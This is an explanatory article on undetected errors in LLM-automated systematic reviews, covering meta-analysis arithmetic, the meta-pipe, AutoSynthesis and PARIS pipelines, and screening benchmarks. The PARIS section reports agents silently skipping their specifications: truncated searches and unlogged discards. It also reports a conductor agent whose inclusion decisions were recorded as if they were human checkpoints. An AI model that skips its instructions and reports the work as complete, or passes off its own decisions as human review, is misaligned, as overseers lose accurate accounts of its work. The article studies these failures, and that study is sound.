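# Silent errors in AI-automated systematic reviews and meta-analyses

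## How systematic reviews are made and which steps AI now performs

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and summarises all the research on a question using methods fixed in advance. Many include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from several studies into one estimate. Doctors, guideline panels and governments rely on systematic reviews because a single trial is often too small to settle a question. A traditional review takes about 1,100 person-hours and 67 weeks, according to estimates cited in *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026).

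AI systems now do parts of a systematic review, and several research groups have built systems that attempt all of it. The newer ones run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write language. Their main attraction is speed. The main worry is errors that don't show in the finished review. A review can miss a trial, misread a number or count a fabricated study and still have tidy tables, a plausible estimate and a full reference list. Such errors can enter at almost any step.

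### Finding and choosing the studies

Reviewers begin with a protocol, a written plan that states the question, which studies will be eligible and how the team will analyse them. In health research the question usually has four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcomes. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, requires its authors to define eligibility in advance. A team that chose its criteria after seeing the results could bias the review's conclusion, even unintentionally.

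The team then searches bibliographic databases such as PubMed and trial registries (public databases where researchers list trials, ideally before they start), and follows up reference lists. A broad search returns many irrelevant records. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews from Cochrane and two other publishers with high standards, and found that the average review had 5,772 records to screen after duplicates were removed.

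Screening means deciding which of those records meet the criteria, first from the title and abstract and then from the full text. Ideally, two people screen independently and then settle their disagreements. Recall and precision measure how well a search or screening process works. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of eligible studies that the process finds. Precision is the share of selected studies that are eligible. Suppose 20 of 5,000 records are eligible, and a screener passes 100 records, of which 19 are eligible. Recall is 19/20, or 95%, and precision is 19/100, or 19%. The 81 ineligible records take some time to read, but the full-text stage removes them. Nobody looks at the missed study again, so reviewers accept low precision to get high recall.

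### Turning papers into one number

In data extraction, reviewers copy study details and results from the papers into a structured table. This also requires judgement, because papers often report results in a form that the analysis cannot use directly. For example, if a paper gives a difference between two groups with a 95% confidence interval, the reviewer has to calculate the standard error (SE), which measures how far the estimate would typically fall from the true value by chance. For large samples, this means dividing the width of the interval by 3.92 (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*). A trial's weight in the meta-analysis depends on its SE, so misreading one limit of the interval changes that weight.

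The team also makes a risk-of-bias assessment, a structured judgement of whether each study's design and conduct could distort its result. For example, they check whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get and whether many patients dropped out of one group. In making this assessment, they assume that the study took place as described.

Then the team pools the results. Adding all the patients together as if they had taken part in one big trial breaks the randomisation and gives the wrong answer, as Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis* explains. A plain average of the trial results would give a trial of 100 people the same say as a trial of 400. The usual solution is a weighted average, and the commonest version is the inverse-variance method, which Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe in the Cochrane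 Handbook. With y for a trial's result and w for its weight:

- weight: w = 1/SE²
- pooled estimate = Σwy / Σw
- SE of the pooled estimate = 1/√Σw
- 95% confidence interval = pooled estimate ± 1.96 × SE

In an invented example, five trials compare a treatment with a placebo on a symptom scale, and a positive difference is a benefit. The standard deviation (SD), the spread of patients' scores, is 10 in every arm, so each trial's standard error (SE) is √(10²/n + 10²/n) for n patients per arm.

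| Trial | Patients per arm | Difference (y) | SE | Weight (w) | Share of total weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 9% | 0.08 to 7.92 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 36% | -0.96 to 2.96 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 9% | -1.92 to 5.92 |
| D | 200 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 36% | -1.96 to 1.96 |
| E | 50 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 9% | -2.92 to 4.92 |

The weights and the weighted results (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.25) both add up to 2.75, so the pooled estimate is 1.0. Its SE is 1/√2.75, or 0.60, and the confidence interval runs from -0.18 to 2.18. Because the interval includes zero, the review finds no clear benefit, though it does not show that the treatment fails. Trial A on its own would have suggested that the treatment works. A plain average of the five differences would have been 1.6.

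This calculation is a fixed-effect analysis, and its confidence interval normally assumes that all five trials estimate exactly the same effect. That is often implausible, since patients, doses and hospitals differ. A random-effects model assumes instead that each trial has its own true effect, and that these effects vary around an average with variance τ² (tau-squared). Each trial's weight becomes 1/(SE² + τ²). If τ² were 2, a large trial's weight would fall from 1 to 1/3, and a small trial's from 1/4 to 1/6. Each small trial's share of the total weight would rise from 9% to 14%, and the SE of the pooled estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.93. Deeks and colleagues warn that giving small trials more weight is harmful when they are the biased ones, which can happen if small trials with unremarkable results stay unpublished.

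The usual measure of how much trials disagree is I², the percentage of the variation between their results that reflects real differences rather than chance. It is calculated from Q = Σw(y − pooled estimate)². If the results differed only by chance, Q would be about the number of trials minus one. I² is the excess over that figure as a share of Q, with negative values counted as zero. In the example, Q is 3.5 against an expected 4, so I² is 0. The estimate of τ² is also 0, so the random-effects model gives the same answer as before. With so few trials, I² is very uncertain. It also compares only the trials in the table, so it cannot reveal a missing trial or a false result that agrees with the rest.

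Finally, the team rates the certainty of the evidence. Most health reviews that do this use GRADE, which rates the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the patients or treatments studied differ somewhat from those in the review question), imprecision or signs of unpublished results. In the example, they would probably lower it for imprecision, because the interval runs from a trivial harm to a benefit of two points. A guideline panel then weighs the pooled estimate and its rating against side effects, costs and what patients want, and issues a recommendation. Reviews inform education and environmental policy in much the same way.

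### One AI pipeline, step by step

Lin and Yeh, two physicians, published meta-pipe in June 2026, an open-source pipeline that covers the whole review process in ten stages. It is a good case to follow because they list its weak points in detail. It runs on two of Anthropic's Claude models that have since been superseded, the larger Opus 4 for reasoning and the cheaper Haiku 3.5 for simple sorting. A human must make a decision at five points in the process.

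A person defines the PICO question, and the LLM then drafts the search. An expert must review the draft before it runs, although this check is not one of the five formal decision points. By default, the pipeline searches only PubMed and Scopus. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that this falls short of Cochrane's search requirements, because it leaves out Embase and CENTRAL, Cochrane's database of trials.

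For screening, the LLM reads each title and abstract and answers include, exclude or uncertain, with a short reason. It does this twice, with a little randomness in its output, and people settle the cases where the two passes differ. The pipeline also computes Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A kappa below 0.60 indicates that the criteria are too vague and need human attention. The two passes resemble the traditional pair of reviewers, but Lin and Yeh call the comparison a test of stability because the same model makes both. If the model wrongly excludes the same trial twice, the passes agree and the error isn't flagged for a person to check.

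For extraction, the pipeline gives the LLM the full text of each paper and a template for values such as numbers per group, effect estimate, confidence limits and follow-up. The LLM is instructed to copy values exactly and to write "NR" for any the paper does not report. Software then checks that the values fall in a sensible range and are consistent with each other. Lin and Yeh concede that the pipeline cannot reliably read figures, supplementary files or complex tables that run over several pages. They also name subtler errors, such as taking a number from the wrong table or confusing the intention-to-treat result (everyone, in the group they were assigned to) with the per-protocol result (only those who followed the treatment). A per-protocol figure looks ordinary and could easily pass a range check. People review flagged items at this stage, but the confidence scores used to sort them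 come from the LLM itself and are not calibrated against real accuracy.

The LLM also proposes risk-of-bias judgements, which a person must review. The pooling is done without the LLM, by ordinary statistical code in the language R that fits a random-effects model, adjusts the confidence interval and calculates I². When the LLM writes the manuscript, the pipeline takes the effect estimates straight from the R output so that the LLM cannot invent them. This safeguard does not catch earlier errors, so if a wrong number entered the table at extraction, the manuscript will report the resulting estimate. The pipeline then suggests GRADE ratings for a person to confirm, and scans the text for 12 patterns of overclaiming, such as the phrase "consistently improves" when I² is 72%. Lin and Yeh have not measured the precision or recall of that scan.

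Lin and Yeh report no accuracy data for the pipeline. They contrast it with otto-SR, an earlier system whose developers reproduced 12 Cochrane reviews, and say a similar test of their own is under way. They roughly estimate that if each of ten stages were right 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain would be right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). They consider this too pessimistic, since people correct some errors and the statistical code adds no LLM errors. They add that many errors do not compound, because a wrongly excluded study is "simply absent" from later stages. However, an absent trial still changes the pooled estimate, and it leaves nothing for later stages to correct. Lin and Yeh regard the human decision points as a way to build trust, and leave open whether these also improve accuracy.

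### Ranking tools, assistants and agents

AI tools for systematic reviews differ a lot in how much of the work they leave to a person.

Ranking tools are the oldest and most established. The reviewer labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, the software learns from the labels and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list, and the cycle repeats. Rayyan and ASReview work this way. A person still makes every inclusion decision until the team stops reading. Related tools use classifiers to recognise one type of study. Cochrane has used machine learning to identify randomised trials since 2016.

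With an LLM assistant, the model makes the first judgement or drafts the table, and a person checks it. Cochrane and three partner organisations have this arrangement in mind in their joint policy, *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). The statement calls for human oversight of any AI use, and for full reporting wherever AI makes or suggests a judgement.

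End-to-end agents feed each step's output into the next. In *AutoSynthesis* (2026), one LLM agent writes the protocol, another composes the search query and others read the papers, while fixed code does the statistics. The paper's demonstrations used the agent's default protocol, so even the detailed rules of the review came from the model. meta-pipe covers the same range of steps but stops for human decisions along the way. These systems are cheap to run. *LUMEN* (Huang and Lin, 2026) reports a measured cost of $19 to $29 for a complete review by 11 LLM agents, close to the $15 to $30 that Lin and Yeh projected for meta-pipe. Accuracy is harder to achieve. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes one of the newest such systems, reports an F1 score of 77% over seven test cases, almost ten points above the best alternative tested. F1 combines precision and recall. If the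 two were equal, a score of 77% would mean that 23% of the output was wrong and 23% of the correct items were missing.

Few published reviews report using AI, despite this burst of development. Scotti and colleagues found that none of 361 reviews from 2017 reported using machine learning, compared with 26 of 214 (12%) from 2024. Another 37% of the 2024 reviews used software with optional machine learning but did not report whether it was switched on. The true share for 2024 could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 49%, though the upper figure is probably too high because some teams will have finished screening before the feature existed. Of the 121 reviews in the whole sample that reported using machine learning, 115 used it for screening and one for data extraction.

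Other counts show a similar pattern. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, published in February 2026, covers 111 health reviews that reported AI use. Title and abstract screening accounted for 88 of the uses, and no review relied on fully autonomous AI. In *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026) examined 188 reviews with a formal statement about AI, found through a May 2025 search. In 92% of them, the authors reported using the tools only for writing, such as polishing the English. Research on the tools has grown faster than their declared use. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026) gathered 222 evaluations of 65 tools from January 2021 to early 2025. More than half of the evaluations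 dated from 2024, 62% covered title and abstract screening, and 26% covered data extraction.

These usage counts all depend on what authors chose to disclose, and they end in 2025 or earlier, before meta-pipe, *LUMEN* and *AutoSynthesis* existed. Present use is almost certainly higher, but nobody has a good figure for it. Better figures may come from Cochrane (2026), which has added an AI disclosure subheading to all its reviews and has begun testing AI tools in live reviews through a study called CESAR.

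## What makes an error silent

Engineers call a failure silent when a program keeps running and returns something that looks normal. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for systems that combine several LLM agents, about 75% of failures raised no error and ended in a plausible but unusable answer. These failures became apparent only when someone inspected the output. Errors in systematic reviews can be harder to notice, because inspecting the finished review may not reveal them.

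An error here means a departure from the review's own stated methods or from what its sources contain. It is silent when three conditions hold:

1. The review is complete and well formed, with every part that a reader expects.
2. No step reported a failure. The search ran, the software accepted the numbers and the statistical model produced an estimate.
3. Finding the error takes a source outside the report, such as an original paper, a trial registry or a fresh search.

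A crashed search or a blank chart is visible, and someone will probably fix it. Percentages that add up to 130 are visible too, because a careful reader can spot them from the report alone. A sentence such as "we did not search Embase" discloses a limitation. Readers can't tell how the omission affected the results, but they know to allow for it.

Reasonable differences of judgement aren't errors. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data behind it, on the premise that researchers can justifiably analyse the same dataset in different ways. Two review teams may likewise disagree about whether people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems are a fair measure of persuasion. Neither team has made an error if each states its rule and follows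 it, but a team that states one rule and applies another has made an error.

### A finished review with a different answer

In a July 2026 demonstration by its developers, *AutoSynthesis* reviewed whether LLMs are more persuasive than people. The review took about half an hour and cost around $1.50. Its report had a flow diagram (28 records found, 8 studies included), a forest plot showing each result beside the pooled estimate, a risk-of-bias assessment and several checks for unpublished studies.

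*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) was an existing expert review of the same topic. It screened 112 records and included seven studies with 17,422 participants. Maier and Feuerriegel also helped develop *AutoSynthesis*. Both reviews express the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. A positive g favours the LLM.

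| | Expert review | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 7 | 8 |
| Effect estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled g | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | -0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |

The two reviews reached different conclusions about whether LLMs persuade better. The experts' interval includes zero, and they found insufficient evidence of any difference between LLMs and people. The automated review's interval excludes zero, and its developers concluded that LLM messages were more persuasive on average than the messages they were compared with. Each pooled estimate also lies outside the other review's interval, but both are small. The automated review's g of 0.143 would put the average person who read an LLM message above about 56% of the comparison group, against 51% for the experts' g of 0.020.

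The developers nevertheless call this close agreement, because the estimates differ by only 0.123 and the intervals overlap. The overlap runs from 0.059 to 0.093, which is less than a quarter of either interval. The developers also apply a tolerance of ±0.20, taken from the reanalysis project described above. The analysts in that project all worked from the same data, so the tolerance allowed for their choices of method. These two reviews pooled partly different studies, so a gap between them can also come from missing evidence. The tolerance is also very wide for a benchmark so close to zero. Any estimate from -0.18 to 0.22 counts as agreement, but with an interval as narrow as the automated review's, -0.18 would have meant that people were clearly more persuasive than LLMs.

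The developers also argue for correcting the system's recall from five of the experts' seven studies (71.4%) to six (85.7%). The search never found one of the two missing studies. It found the other, but the system couldn't get the PDF, and the corrected figure apparently gives credit for that one. This is a fair way to grade the search, but neither study contributed any data to the pooled estimate. Based on the participant numbers in Hölbling and colleagues, the two studies held 9,145 of the 17,422 participants, more than half, although they would have had less than half the weight under the random-effects model. Only the study that the search missed was a fully silent loss, because the system kept no record of it. The system logs papers that it cannot obtain, so anyone who opens the log can see the other loss.

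*AutoSynthesis* also included three studies that the experts had not. One came out after the experts' search, so including it was not an error. Another measured people's preferences for LLM-written messages instead of whether the messages persuaded them, and the lead author of the expert review judged it off topic. The eligibility agent's instructions help explain why this study was included. The agent was supposed to include a paper when in doubt, because later steps would verify it. But those steps mostly check numbers, which can be correct even when a paper is off topic.

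The remaining addition was a preprint, which the developers counted as relevant. It is almost certainly an earlier version of a paper already in the analysis. The system's study tables list both with the same first author and the same three experiments, on a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a set of four policies. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) describes those three experiments, and an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes the work at its preprint stage. The system removes duplicates by comparing titles, and the title had changed between versions. Six of the 20 estimates therefore seem to be three experiments counted twice, which would make the confidence interval too narrow. The report included a test that removes one result at a time, and the pooled estimate barely changed. That test is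 little help here, because removing one copy of an experiment leaves the other in.

The comparison is also flawed, because the question given to the system allowed "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which includes experiments that compare LLM messages with neutral text. In the smoking-ban experiment by Bai and colleagues, LLM messages raised support by 3.62 points on a 101-point scale compared with a neutral text on an unrelated subject, but by 0.26 points (interval -1.60 to 2.12) compared with messages written by people. Their third experiment had no human-written messages, so it cannot show whether LLMs persuade better than people. At least part of the pooled estimate therefore measures only whether LLM messages persuade anyone.

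The developers attribute the gap between the reviews mainly to the literature search. The duplicate experiments and the looser comparison are also plausible causes, and nobody has published a rerun that separates the effects of all three.

### Skipped instructions

The second condition, that no step reports a failure, is easier to study when a system keeps its working files. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system and audits the files from two complete runs. The system produces thematic reviews without a meta-analysis. A conductor agent passes each step to one of 15 specialised LLM agents, which follows a written specification. The conductor checks that the expected output file exists and is well formed before it starts the next step.

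One run in October 2026 reviewed research on AI-assisted systematic reviews. The specification required the search agent to fetch every page of results, but the agent used a web tool that cut the pages short, and it captured only the first five or six records for most of its 25 queries to OpenAlex, a free index of research papers. It stored one-sentence paraphrases, with a median length of 68 characters, instead of the abstracts, and the screening agent worked from those. The search agent also discarded off-topic records without logging them, and the run continued through all of this because the files existed.

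The finished review covered 123 papers in about 8,650 words with five figures, and the system's reviewing agent recommended accepting it with minor revisions. A reader would have had trouble seeing what had gone wrong. The run had included 94% of the papers it screened, which looks like the result of a very precise search. Tools for removing duplicate records exist, but no included paper dealt with the task, so a reader could mistake the omission for a gap in the research. The number of included papers was 114 in the screening agent's summary, 117 in its table of topics, 125 in its decision log and 123 in the final dataset. The reviewing agent missed these discrepancies, although it had instructions to check the counts against the log.

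Cruz and colleagues conclude that rules that exist only as instructions to an LLM can be "skipped silently or ...". They could detect the deviations afterwards from the saved files. The automatic checks did not prevent any deviations because they tested only whether a file existed, not whether the agent had followed its specification. Their main remedy is to move such rules into code, for example by writing a search program that always fetches every page.

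The human checkpoints in PARIS also depend on instructions. In the other run, on chatbots in higher education, the researcher was supposed to decide on 72 borderline papers but told the conductor to do it. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule and overruled the screening agent on 15 of them. The files record the delegation, but the pipeline does not distinguish the conductor's decisions from human ones. A statement that the review "passed a human checkpoint" could therefore be wrong without anything in the review looking odd.

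The two runs show that a detailed specification is weak evidence that the work followed it, though two runs are too few to show how often LLMs skip instructions. This matters because a review's methods section often resembles the specification more than the log of what was done.

### Hard cases

An invented reference meets all three conditions. It looks like any other reference, no step fails, and a reader has to look it up to discover that the paper doesn't exist, though one search is enough. PARIS requires every citation to match a paper in the review's dataset, and its reviewing agent is supposed to check this. If the agent does so, it flags an invented reference, but the same mistake is silent in a pipeline without that check.

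Two errors can also cancel out. In the invented five-trial example from the previous section, trial A found a benefit of 4 points and trial C a benefit of 2, with equal weights. If an LLM recorded both as 3, the pooled estimate would still be 1.0, with the same confidence interval and an I² of 0. Comparing the pooled estimate with a correct review's wouldn't reveal the errors, but they would no longer cancel if someone used the trials separately. Trial A's own confidence interval, for instance, would run from -0.92 to 6.92 and include zero, which the true interval doesn't. Both entries are therefore silent errors, even though the pooled result is right. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a category for a similar problem, "hollow convergence", in which a model gives the correct answer but its reasoning is incomplete or impossible to verify.

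Retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, is harder to classify. Suppose a team copies a trial's results correctly and the journal retracts the trial two years later. If the data were invented, the pooled estimate was wrong from the day the review came out, even though the team followed its methods. The definition counts this as a silent error because it includes the patients as well as the papers among a review's sources. If the journal withdrew the paper over a copyright dispute, the numbers may be sound and there may be no error. When the data were invented, the retraction notice makes an existing error easy to find for anyone who checks the included studies against a list of retractions.

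Whether an error is silent therefore depends on which checks people run, and an unchanged error can stop being silent when the checks change. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyzed eight weeks of failures in a working LLM agent system. It found that thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, but stopped 87% of incidents from recurring. The best detector of new kinds was a person reading the output. For a systematic review, that person would also need to read the sources.

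### What would reveal the error

A useful way to classify silent errors is by the most accessible source that would expose them.

| Source needed | Examples of errors | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source papers | A misread number, an off-topic study, an experiment counted twice, a published study that the search missed | Reread the included papers and search for others |
| Trial registry | A completed trial with no publication, an outcome that the published paper leaves out | Compare registered trials and outcomes with those in the review |
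| Raw patient data | Invented patients in a trial whose paper reads normally | Obtain the file with a row for each patient and examine it for signs of fabrication |
| Nothing available | An unregistered and unpublished trial, invented data in a file that no longer exists | No check is possible at present |

The errors identified in *AutoSynthesis* all belong in the top row, but having the papers is not enough to catch them. The system already has an agent that compares each extracted number with its source paper. A number for the wrong comparison passes this check because it does appear in the paper. The checker also has to determine whether it is the number the review needs. Comparing the finished review with an earlier expert review can help, but only with errors the experts avoided.

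Working files like those of PARIS make errors in the top row much quicker to find, since they show where the search stopped or which papers were dropped. They record only what the system did, so they can't show that a trial was invented or that a company kept its results private.

An error can change rows when the available data change. For example, a possible fabrication leaves the bottom row if the trial team releases its patient data, and enters that row if the team deletes the data. No study can count the errors in the bottom row, so any measured rate of silent errors leaves them out.

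## Relevant studies lost in searching and screening

In the invented five-trial example, the pooled estimate was 1.0 with a confidence interval from -0.18 to 2.18, so the review found no clear benefit. Suppose an AI pipeline finds all five trials but can't download the PDF of trial D, which had 200 patients per arm and found no difference. The other four trials have a total weight of 1.75. Their weighted results still add up to 2.75, because D contributed zero. The pooled estimate becomes 2.75/1.75, or 1.57, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 3.05, so the review now reports a benefit.

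The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem. I² is still 0 because the results of the four remaining trials are consistent, and four trials are too few for the standard tests for missing studies. Removing one trial at a time would show that the result is fragile, since the benefit is no longer clear without A or without C. But many small meta-analyses are equally fragile when no trial is missing, so this wouldn't indicate that a fifth trial exists.

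### How a published study drops out

A search can miss a relevant study because the database doesn't contain it. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, looked up the 16,088 studies behind 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses and found the main report of 88.6% of the studies in PubMed, so even a perfect PubMed search would have missed more than one in ten.

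A query can also miss a study in the database if the record uses different words. In *A simplified search strategy for identifying randomised controlled trials for systematic reviews*, 11 of 29 trials missed by a shortened search were only in the database Embase, but ten were in MEDLINE, the main component of PubMed. Some questions are also hard to put into a query. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested search tools on published meta-analyses, and one of the two hardest was about how women take part in delivering water and sanitation programmes, a role that titles seldom mention.

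The abstract used for screening may leave out the detail that decides eligibility. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) point out in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* that some criteria, such as the year or place of publication, can rarely be checked from an abstract. Pipelines can make this worse by shortening the abstract. One of the systems in MetaSyn screens only the first 500 characters, or about 80 words, which may end before the results.

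The full text of a relevant study may be behind a paywall or otherwise unavailable. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, could not obtain 63 of the 922 papers they wanted to read. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, had the full text of only 1,012 of the 1,819 records that passed their abstract screening. A human team can ask a library or write to the author, but an automated pipeline usually continues without the paper. *AutoSynthesis* lost one of the experts' seven studies this way. Zabaleta and Lin also found that some smaller models gave a usable yes or no for only about 40% of the full texts they did have. What happens to the rest depends on how the software treats an unreadable reply.

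Finally, a model can misapply a criterion even when it has all the information it needs. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* found that LLMs tended to apply criteria literally and excluded more studies as the criteria became more complex. Human reviewers usually pass doubtful abstracts on to full-text review. Prompts that tolerated small mismatches raised sensitivity to 0.98 (0.74 to 1.00), but the researchers wrote those prompts after examining which studies the models had missed.

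A review's flow diagram counts the records that enter and leave at each stage. It gives very different amounts of help with these losses:

| How the study drops out | Trace in the flow diagram |
|---|---|
| The database doesn't hold it | None |
| The query misses it | None |
| The screener wrongly excludes it from its abstract | One more in the total of excluded records, usually with no title or reason |
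| Nobody can get the full text | One more under "reports not retrieved" |
| The screener wrongly excludes it from its full text | One more under a stated reason, sometimes with a reference in an appendix |
| An LLM receives it and leaves it out without recording a decision | None, unless the totals don't add up |

If the pipeline in the example reports its failed download, a reader can see that one paper is missing but not that it held 36% of the weight. Even when a review gives a reason for excluding studies, readers can't always check it. *Reasons for missing evidence in rehabilitation meta-analyses* examined 131 reviews, of which 77 had excluded studies for not reporting a relevant outcome. Of those 77, 60 did not list the studies they had excluded.

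### Why a finished review doesn't reveal its recall

A finished review shows how many eligible studies the team found, but not how many exist. A review that includes 20 eligible studies has a recall of 100% if 20 exist and 50% if 40 exist, and it looks the same in both cases.

Figalová and colleagues faced this problem in a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. A lead researcher, a team of four assistants and seven LLM runs each screened the same 1,131 records. The team then read 859 papers in full and judged 316 eligible. They didn't read the remaining 272 because they couldn't obtain 63 and never selected the other 209 for full-text reading, so nobody knows how many of the 272 were eligible. The researchers therefore report "operational recall", the share of the 316 known eligible papers that a screener kept. If a screener kept 262 of them, its operational recall is 83%. If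 30 of the unread papers were also eligible and the screener had rejected them all, its true recall would be 76%. One person had also removed 4,160 records by title alone before the comparison began, and nobody measured the accuracy of that step.

Most tests of AI screening treat the list of studies in a published human review as complete, but it often isn't. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that meta-analyses on sexual signals in animals had missed at least 10% of the relevant primary studies on average.

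Perfect recall on a labelled test set can also mislead. Zabaleta and Lin chose a combination of open-weight LLMs that had found every eligible record in their test set, with a precision of 27.5%. But the test set was part of a batch of 2,000 hand-labelled records, only 52 of which were eligible. They then ran the combination on another 40,981 records. It rejected 36,816, and they checked a random 500 of these and found two that should have been included. At that rate, it would have missed about 147 eligible records while finding 1,767, a recall of about 92%. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the true recall is very unlikely to be 100%.

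### What tests of AI screening have found

Ranking tools save work only if the team can stop reading before the end of the list. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested whether stopping early is safe. They repeated the searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and asked GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025 version) to rank the 144,120 abstracts by how likely they were to qualify for inclusion. The prompt gave each review's PICO criteria and an example of an included trial. A team that read only the top 15% would have missed 110 of the 535 main trial reports. To find all 535, it would have had to read 89% of the abstracts.

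The same researchers tried ASReview, which learns from the reviewer's decisions, on ten of the reviews. It placed 89% of the included publications in the first 500 abstracts. They stopped there, so the remaining 46 publications might have turned up soon afterwards. They conclude that people still need to read every abstract to find every study.

In other tests, the model makes a decision on each record. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 23 Cochrane reviews. On 119,695 records from repeated searches, the best pairings of model and prompt had a sensitivity between 0.756 and 1.000. Their precision was between 0.004 and 0.096, so at worst a person would have had to read 250 records for each eligible one. The team also combined models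 with each other or with a person, and 66 of these combinations missed no eligible records in a development set of 800. On the full set, the best precision among the combinations fell from 0.458 to 0.145, because eligible records are much rarer in a real search.

Those models are old, but Huotala and colleagues found in October 2026 that newer ones missed more relevant papers. They compared eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven older ones on a sample of 1,726 papers from 24 software engineering reviews. The newer models wrongly excluded 59% of the relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for the older ones.

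Newer models seem to include papers more selectively. Of the papers Opus 4.7 included, 75% were relevant, compared with 51% for the older GPT-4o. But Opus 4.7 found only 38% of the relevant papers, while GPT-4o found 64%. Opus 4.7 still scored highest on the study's main measure, which credits correct exclusions as well as correct inclusions, so a review team that chose its model by that score would miss more relevant papers than one that used GPT-4o.

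These losses are much larger than those in the Cochrane tests, and the models are probably not the main reason. In a larger run of nine models on all 34,528 papers, the share of relevant papers lost varied much more between reviews (from 18% to 85%) than between models. Criteria and prompts matter a great deal. Zabaleta and Lin raised their screening score, which favours recall over precision, by 29% just by telling models to reason explicitly about inclusion and exclusion. Huotala and colleagues also ran most of the newer models at a low reasoning setting, though their earlier work had found little benefit from more reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have since been superseded, so the figures may not hold for the latest models.

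### Tests that include the search

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues asked six LLMs to find the 18 studies in the team's own review of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer. The researchers used plain prompts like those a team without special training might write. In April 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 13 of the 18. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high found nine and Grok 3 eight.

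Gemini's errors had become harder to notice. Two months earlier, its predecessor had found none of the studies and listed 30 papers that don't exist, which a few searches would reveal. All 13 papers on the April list were real and eligible, but nothing in the list suggested that five more were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure was obvious in both rounds because it replied that it had no access to PubMed.

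MetaSyn, published in June 2026, is larger and shows where relevant studies are lost. Its current version has 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, 86 of them reserved for testing, and a shared collection of 140,585 PubMed articles. A system gets the research question in PICO form, searches the collection and writes a report that lists the studies it included. Xie and colleagues then compare that list with the original reviewers' list.

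The best search tool put 91.7% of the right articles among its top 200 results. When an LLM read those 200 abstracts and wrote the report in one go, its list contained only about half of the right articles (51.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of three models, and 48.4% for GPT-5.4). Even when GPT-5.4 was given only the right articles, it listed just 48.0% of them, and eight of its 86 reports listed none. Most of the losses therefore occurred after the search. The models did not record a decision on each article, so these losses belong in the last row of the table above.

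A system that explicitly screened the abstracts, in batches of 25, before writing the report did no better overall. It lost 21% of the right articles in the search and 40% in screening, and kept 39%. It cut abstracts to 500 characters, which probably explains some of the screening loss. The benchmark is somewhat unfair to the models, because the original reviewers could read full texts and the models mostly worked from abstracts. But it counts only studies that its developers could match to PubMed, about two-thirds of the listed titles in the test reviews, so it leaves out many of the hardest to find.

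### Random and systematic losses

Suppose the five-trial review loses one trial at random. The pooled estimate would be 0.70 without A, 1.00 without B, 0.90 without C, 1.57 without D and 1.00 without E. These average 1.03, almost the same as the full result. Random losses make confidence intervals wider, but they don't raise or lower estimates on average across many reviews. They can still distort the estimate in a single review, as the loss of D does.

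LLMs lose some relevant papers almost at random. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and records. Recall was about 82% to 83% in both runs, but the model kept 29 of the 316 eligible papers in only one of them. A team that ran the model once could not have known which papers it had lost by chance.

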